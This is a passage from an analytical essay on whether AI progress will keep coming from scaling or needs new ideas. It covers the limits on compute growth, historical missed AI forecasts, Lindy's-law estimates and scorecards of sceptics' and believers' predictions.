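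Larger pre-training runs alone might have produced the same gains more slowly. If reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in compute, they could have made up the difference in time. Epoch AI's index suggests a longer wait, because at 6 points a year, models that don't reason would have needed about five years to gain what the best models gained in a little over two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to models that don't reason, since companies had less incentive to improve them once reasoning worked. It also assumes that there would have been enough text to train on.

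The broad hypothesis did much better. Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and automated proof search are new ways to turn compute into ability, and the companies with the largest computers were the first to make most of them work. The best counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. But DeepSeek was following an approach that OpenAI had already shown was worth pursuing.

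Ilya Sutskever credits both ideas and scale for AI's progress. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field has now returned to research. Yet progress since 2024 has not required a new architecture. Reasoning models are still transformers, and the new ideas were mostly about how to train and use them.

Sam Altman made two statements in 2026 that seem to conflict. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus quotes him as betting that "there is another new architecture to find", one that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus took this as a retreat, since Altman had said fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. According to The Decoder, Altman later called betting against scaling misguided in a talk at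 Stanford, where he cited an OpenAI model's recent disproof of a conjecture as evidence that such models can discover new knowledge.

The two statements are compatible if Altman holds the broad version of the hypothesis, and his example even supports that version. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from modest on small computers to enormous on large ones, so another such invention would most benefit whoever had the most compute. Altman also suggested using AI to help find it. Marcus is right that this falls short of saying that today's design is enough.

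### What the sceptics are building instead

Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on the best-known alternative. His design, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), learns to predict a summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree, a program that predicts pixels has to predict how each leaf will move, while a JEPA model can ignore the leaves and predict where the ball will go. LeCun wants to combine this with a part that acts and learns from the consequences.

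Transformer describes an early result from LeCun's time at Meta, in which a robot using a model called V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen. That is encouraging for robotics, where useful data is scarce, but it is still far from the abstract planning, such as planning a product launch, that LeCun's supporters hope such models will eventually do. Transformer reports that other start-ups are betting on reinforcement learning or on combining neural networks with explicit rules, and that at least one won't disclose its approach.

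None of these programmes has yet produced a general system that rivals the best language models. They have had much less time and money, so this is only weak evidence that they won't. Language models have also started to do some of what the sceptics said was missing. In the ARC games, Astra wrote itself compact notes recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should come next. These notes look a lot like a world model, although they described a small grid with fixed rules. A real kitchen is less predictable, and Altman himself accepts that world models matter for robots.

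The alternatives may also need large computers. Google DeepMind said at the start of 2025 that it planned "massive generative models that simulate the world". A model that learns from video must process far more data than one that learns from text. If LeCun is right about the architecture, the strict hypothesis is wrong, but the companies that bought the most chips may still benefit.

### How long can compute keep growing?

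If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030, the largest models will use about 3,000 times as much training compute as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue that long, though several of its own figures suggest that this will be difficult.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, and a company's compute can grow faster than this only if it uses a larger share of the world's chips. If a company used a tenth of the total, and its compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need every AI chip in the world in just under five years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the top companies to take a much larger share within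 a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

Developers have also made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worth it, partly because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

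Power and construction also limit how fast computing power can grow. A data center that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes around two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months, while growth of fivefold a year would require a 6.5-fold increase over the same period. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but this makes the engineering harder.

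Text may run short sooner. If developers used 3,000 times more compute and followed Chinchilla's rule of increasing model size and data in equal proportion, they would need about 55 times as much text. The successor to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 550 trillion. Reinforcement learning eases this shortage because the model generates its own attempts at problems, but someone still has to supply worthwhile problems and a reliable way to grade the attempts.

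Money is probably the firmest limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, it would be spending at a rate of a trillion dollars a year by about the end of 2028, a level the whole industry's capital spending is only now approaching. Investors may pay for some of this growth if revenue keeps rising, but no company can quadruple its spending every year for many more years.

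Better algorithms could drive more of AI's progress as growth in compute slows, but there are reasons to doubt that they would fully replace it. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago group reviewed past algorithmic inventions and found that the most valuable ones had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even a sudden leap in algorithms may bring little progress until companies have computers large enough to use it.

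AI systems that do research might still keep progress going. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what would happen if AI did more and more of the research while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In the model, progress speeds up only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it gets from each unit of compute both grow fast enough. If AI could do nearly every task but became no more efficient, the same chips would have to run more tasks.

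Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, each round of research produces more than enough gains to sustain the next. His best estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress took off in 49% of his simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and none of the fifth with the slowest. The simulations leave out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments, so 49% is probably too high if the best ideas can only be tested on very large computers.

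## Does AI's history of missed forecasts predict another disappointment?

Tadepalli's simulations forecast progress from details of the present, such as how quickly algorithms improve. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and looking at how similar cases turned out. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have promised machines as capable as people and have missed their dates, so on this view we should discount what today's companies promise.

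The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a version of this argument that covers both the AI winters and self-driving cars. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a cycle in which a breakthrough brings confident predictions and a lot of funding, then progress stalls and the funding goes away. Her most recent example was the self-driving cars promised for 2020. She expected the cycle to continue, and blamed it on four mistakes in how people think about intelligence.

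### Mitchell's four fallacies

One mistake is to see every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, as people did with the chess computer Deep Blue and later with GPT-3. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

People also assume that whatever is easy for them will be easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell replies with Moravec's point that tasks people find easy can depend on complex unconscious processing.

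Mitchell takes her third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from Drew McDermott, who later warned of the AI winter. In 1976 he complained about researchers who named the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince themselves it understood anything. She extends the complaint to tests. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by finding statistical shortcuts in the questions, and still be poor at reading.

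The last fallacy she describes is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a large enough computer with the right software would be intelligent. She thinks human intelligence may be inseparable from having a body, emotions and a social life.

These are good reasons to distrust certain arguments for rapid progress, but they aren't evidence that progress will be slow. If a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, some tasks will turn out to be easier than expected. Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines the year before ChatGPT came out. The monkey comparison looks weaker now that the same kind of model writes software, proves theorems and learns unfamiliar games. Her warning about the names of tests has held up better. Her point about bodies is unsettled, because a model can do mathematics without a body, but no robot can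 yet look after a house.

### How wrong were the old forecasts?

For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early AI predictions. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now often exaggerate how much hype there was.

*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article was unreliable. It called Alan Turing "Ronald", for instance. Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence seems weak, because Simon was separating what machines could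 do from what they could do economically, and he was wrong about the former.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than famous quotations. Of those who answered, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median forecast was about 2014. The typical expert was therefore seriously but not absurdly wrong, with a forecast of about 42 years that was at least 12 years too short.

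After 1973, few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The 1980s boom disappointed its customers, but it was mostly about narrow commercial products, so it wasn't a second failed promise of human-level AI. There was therefore only one period of such promises before the present one.

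### Which past cases count?

With so few cases, the answer depends on how one counts them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, estimates the chance that something will happen again after it has happened k times in n cases:

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next AI boom will disappoint can range from 50% to 80%, depending on what counts as a "boom" and a "disappointment". Counting three booms (the 1960s, the 1980s and self-driving cars), all of them disappointments, gives 4/5, or 80%. Adding the deep-learning boom that began in 2012 as a success lowers this to 4/6, or 67%. Also counting self-driving cars as a late success, now that Waymo carries hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, lowers it to 3/6, or 50%.

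The surviving forecasts are also a poor sample. About 70% of the 65 in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that old forecasts were often too vague to score.

Bold predictions are also the easiest to remember. AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), listed four of its five settled forecasts as misses by August, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be more extreme than what most researchers believed. Hardly anyone keeps a similar list of predictions by pessimists such as Lighthill, who thought machine recognition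 of handwriting was completely out of reach.

### Is this boom like the earlier ones?

In the 1960s a few government agencies paid for most American AI research, so it was vulnerable to a change of opinion in Washington. Today's AI companies have paying customers, but so did those of the 1980s, and fast growth in sales did not prevent the second AI winter. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. That is roughly a thousandfold, or about 2.4-fold a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

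AI revenue is now growing faster, and from a much higher base. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the leading AI companies' annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

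Language models also need much less upkeep from customers than expert systems did, and the same model can serve millions of people. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at around $65 billion a year in September, or about $16 billion a quarter, and the company spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. Customers are therefore paying for much of the computing, but compute spending is rising fast, so revenue has to keep growing very quickly too.

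A financial crash could happen without a technical failure. A company might borrow to build data centres because it expects its revenue to rise from $50 billion to $200 billion. If revenue reaches only $100 billion, the company may be unable to pay its lenders, even though its models have improved and its sales have doubled. Something like this happened on a smaller scale when Argo AI closed while Waymo's cars kept getting better.

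The technology could also stall while funding continued. American agencies funded machine translation for about a decade without getting a usable general system, and carmakers kept investing after missing their first deadlines. If next year's models were no better than this year's, AI companies might still need more chips to serve new customers.

However, a fall in investment would probably slow AI more than it did in the 1990s, when researchers benefited from faster computers that offices and households were buying anyway. AI companies now pay for much of the growth in their own computing power, so that growth would slow if they cut their orders. Researchers would still have the existing data centres, which are far larger than anything that survived the earlier winters.

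### How long might a missing idea take?

If language models lack some essential idea, the history of neural networks suggests that it could take decades to find. In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, a gap of 43 years. But he argues that the next gap could easily be short.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One way to justify it is to assume that we are at a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs, so that the fraction of the gap already behind us is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of waiting more than x further years is then

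t/(t + x)

Here t is the number of years since the last advance as large as the one human-level AI would still need. It is 9 if that advance must be as large as the transformer, and 16 if it must be as large as deep learning itself.

| Chance that the advance has arrived | Wait if it is as large as the transformer | Wait if it is as large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
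| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander gives the waiting times for a 25% and a 50% chance. He concludes that even someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should see a 25% chance of it within three to five years, about when people who trust language models expect human-level AI. That is a good answer to anyone who says the need for a new idea makes human-level AI too remote to worry about. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that even the smaller advance will take more than 27 years, so it supports the sceptics' timing about as well.

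The long gap in the history of neural networks doesn't contradict the rule. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have estimated a 21% chance of waiting at least 34 more years, which is what happened. The result depends heavily on which advances count, though. If reasoning models were a big enough advance, the formula starts from 2024 and gives a median wait of only two years.

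Alexander thinks the next wait will be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also points out that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and companies now already have the computers. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs tried alternatives they already had.

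The size of the research effort matters less if most of it goes into language models. If 20,000 researchers work on AI but 95% work on language models, only 1,000 are looking for an alternative. Alexander himself says the labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works. They could move people quickly if scaling stopped working, but adding people can't speed up some research, because each experiment depends on the result of the last.

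Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a more specific objection from Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people can't be turned into one that keeps learning as it works. Developers would have to train a continual learner differently from the start. Another reader replied that labs already train models in other ways besides imitation, and may not have added continual learning because they replace their models every few months anyway. If Byrnes is right, the labs' computers would still be useful, but much of their experience with language models might not be. In 1977 John McCarthy said human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming before the large engineering project. Today's companies have the resources for the project, and the dispute is about whether those resources make the breakthroughs more likely.

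### How have the sceptics' forecasts done?

Rodney Brooks deserves credit for publishing a long list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and scoring them every year. These are some of his predictions about AI and driving, with his verdicts where he has given them.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
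| A talking assistant that remembers long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, products in 2025 | "Too optimistic" |
| Laboratory robot that can deliver a parcel from a van to inside a front door | No earlier than 2025 | None |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | No earlier than 2026 | None |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities by September 2026 |
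| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere a passenger wants in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Similar Waymo service in San Francisco by January 2025 |

In January 2026, Brooks's overall verdict was that he had been a little too optimistic. His predictions about robots support that verdict. He was right that the next big thing would come from a paper already published by 2018, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 post, he marked the prediction about 50 cities as correct ahead of time. That looks safe, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove him wrong.

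Brooks's forecast about the San Francisco taxis is harder to score. He accepted that, eight years before the date he gave, Waymo had something that "looks and feels like" the service he described. But he didn't count the forecast as a miss, because remote workers help the cars and the cars can't stop everywhere a human driver can. He puts such cases in a separate category called "hemming and hawing".

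A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused Brooks of "rules lawyering". The commenter noted that Waymo's test cars had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024, and that Brooks had dismissed some four-legged home robots partly because they weren't safe around children, which the original prediction didn't require. Others replied that remote help doesn't count as a disengagement, and that those robots blundered through clutter instead of navigating around it.

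Brooks's objection to the taxis was reasonable when companies disclosed little about remote help and he understood that it happened every few miles. California's figures now show one stop for remote help every 200 miles. With human help needed so rarely, the service seems close enough to what he predicted for his forecast to count as a miss.

His scoring also has a more general problem. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year can be wrong only if it happens before that year. Someone who gave 2050 for every hard problem in robotics would have a perfect record so far. Brooks's dates are more useful because he often chose years that were quite close, but his scoring doesn't penalize a date that is ten years too late until the event happens.

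In January 2024 he also warned that another AI winter might be close, but it hasn't come by any of the usual measures. The leading companies' revenue has grown more than tenfold since the end of that year, and the models have improved faster than before.

Gary Marcus's record is mixed in a similar way. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. For 2026, he predicted no AGI that year or the next, and that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product". These are sensible forecasts, but like many of Brooks's, they are mostly predictions that something hard won't happen yet.

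Marcus did worse when he disputed what larger models would be able to do. In 2022 he and Alexander argued about whether size would fix GPT-3's errors. For example, when given a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued by saying that the drinker was dead. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, while Marcus thought they showed a lack of understanding that more scale wouldn't supply. Alexander was right about what later models would do, though Marcus can fairly reply that those models are not just bigger. Still, anyone who had relied on GPT-3's errors to forecast the abilities of models four years later would have been badly misled.

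### How have the believers' forecasts done?

Musk's early forecasts about self-driving cars were far off, but his later dates have been less wrong. In 2025 he wanted taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year. Tesla was in none of those cities by then, but it had driverless taxis in eight cities by November 2026. Other executives also missed their dates. Brooks tracks 20 predictions by executives, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025, and he says none of those 18 came true.

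Forecasts about language models, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

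| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

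Todd had been more bullish on AI than most. He now thinks he still underestimated it, partly because he wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That compromise was a kind of outside view, and it made his forecasts too low.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

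This record should make us careful with expert surveys on whether scaling is enough. In the March 2025 survey, most specialists doubted that it is. They may still prove correct, but their profession's forecast for mathematics was off by about 28 years.

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is slightly too strong. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on open-ended machine-learning problems, somewhat too high on one programming test, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Even these enthusiasts expected only $16 billion in revenue, about half the true figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

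Todd also chose a period when AI progress sped up, and measures that mostly track test scores and sales. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. A longer record, such as the one from 1956 to 1973, would make optimists look much worse.

### Why were cars late and language models early?

Part of the difference comes from who made the forecasts. The famous dates for self-driving cars came from executives with cars to sell, while the overcautious forecasts about language models came mainly from outsiders and researchers. Executives in both fields were too optimistic. Musk's forecasts were off by years, and those of the heads of AI companies were typically off by up to a year. Among researchers, Pomerleau's group was only somewhat too optimistic about cars, and the 1,000 researchers were much too pessimistic about mathematics.

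The rest may come from a mistake about percentages. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that raising a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as raising it from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the score to keep rising by two points every six months will forecast 10%.

The same way of reading percentages makes people too optimistic about self-driving cars. A car that handles 99% of situations seems almost finished, although it still lacks most of the nines it needs (99.9%, 99.99% and so on). In both cases people treat the percentage as the share of the job already done, so they underestimate progress when the score is low and overestimate it when the score is high.

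People also misjudged what language required. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright recalls not understanding in 1983 how a machine could learn meaning without people building it in. Language models start with nothing like a dictionary and learn to represent the meanings of words by predicting text. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that a system works much better if people put no linguistic knowledge into it. People made the opposite mistake with driving and underestimated its difficulty, because it feels easy to anyone who has done it for years.

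An older survey shows a similar split. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that AI had progressed faster than experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and playing games. The games result counts against the idea that AI always does best where a computer can score its performance. The robotics result fits the history of self-driving cars, since a robot also has to work reliably in a world that nobody has simplified for it.

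Human-level AI would have to do both kinds of work. Forecasters may therefore keep being surprised by how soon models pass difficult tests and how long it then takes before anyone can trust them with a whole job.
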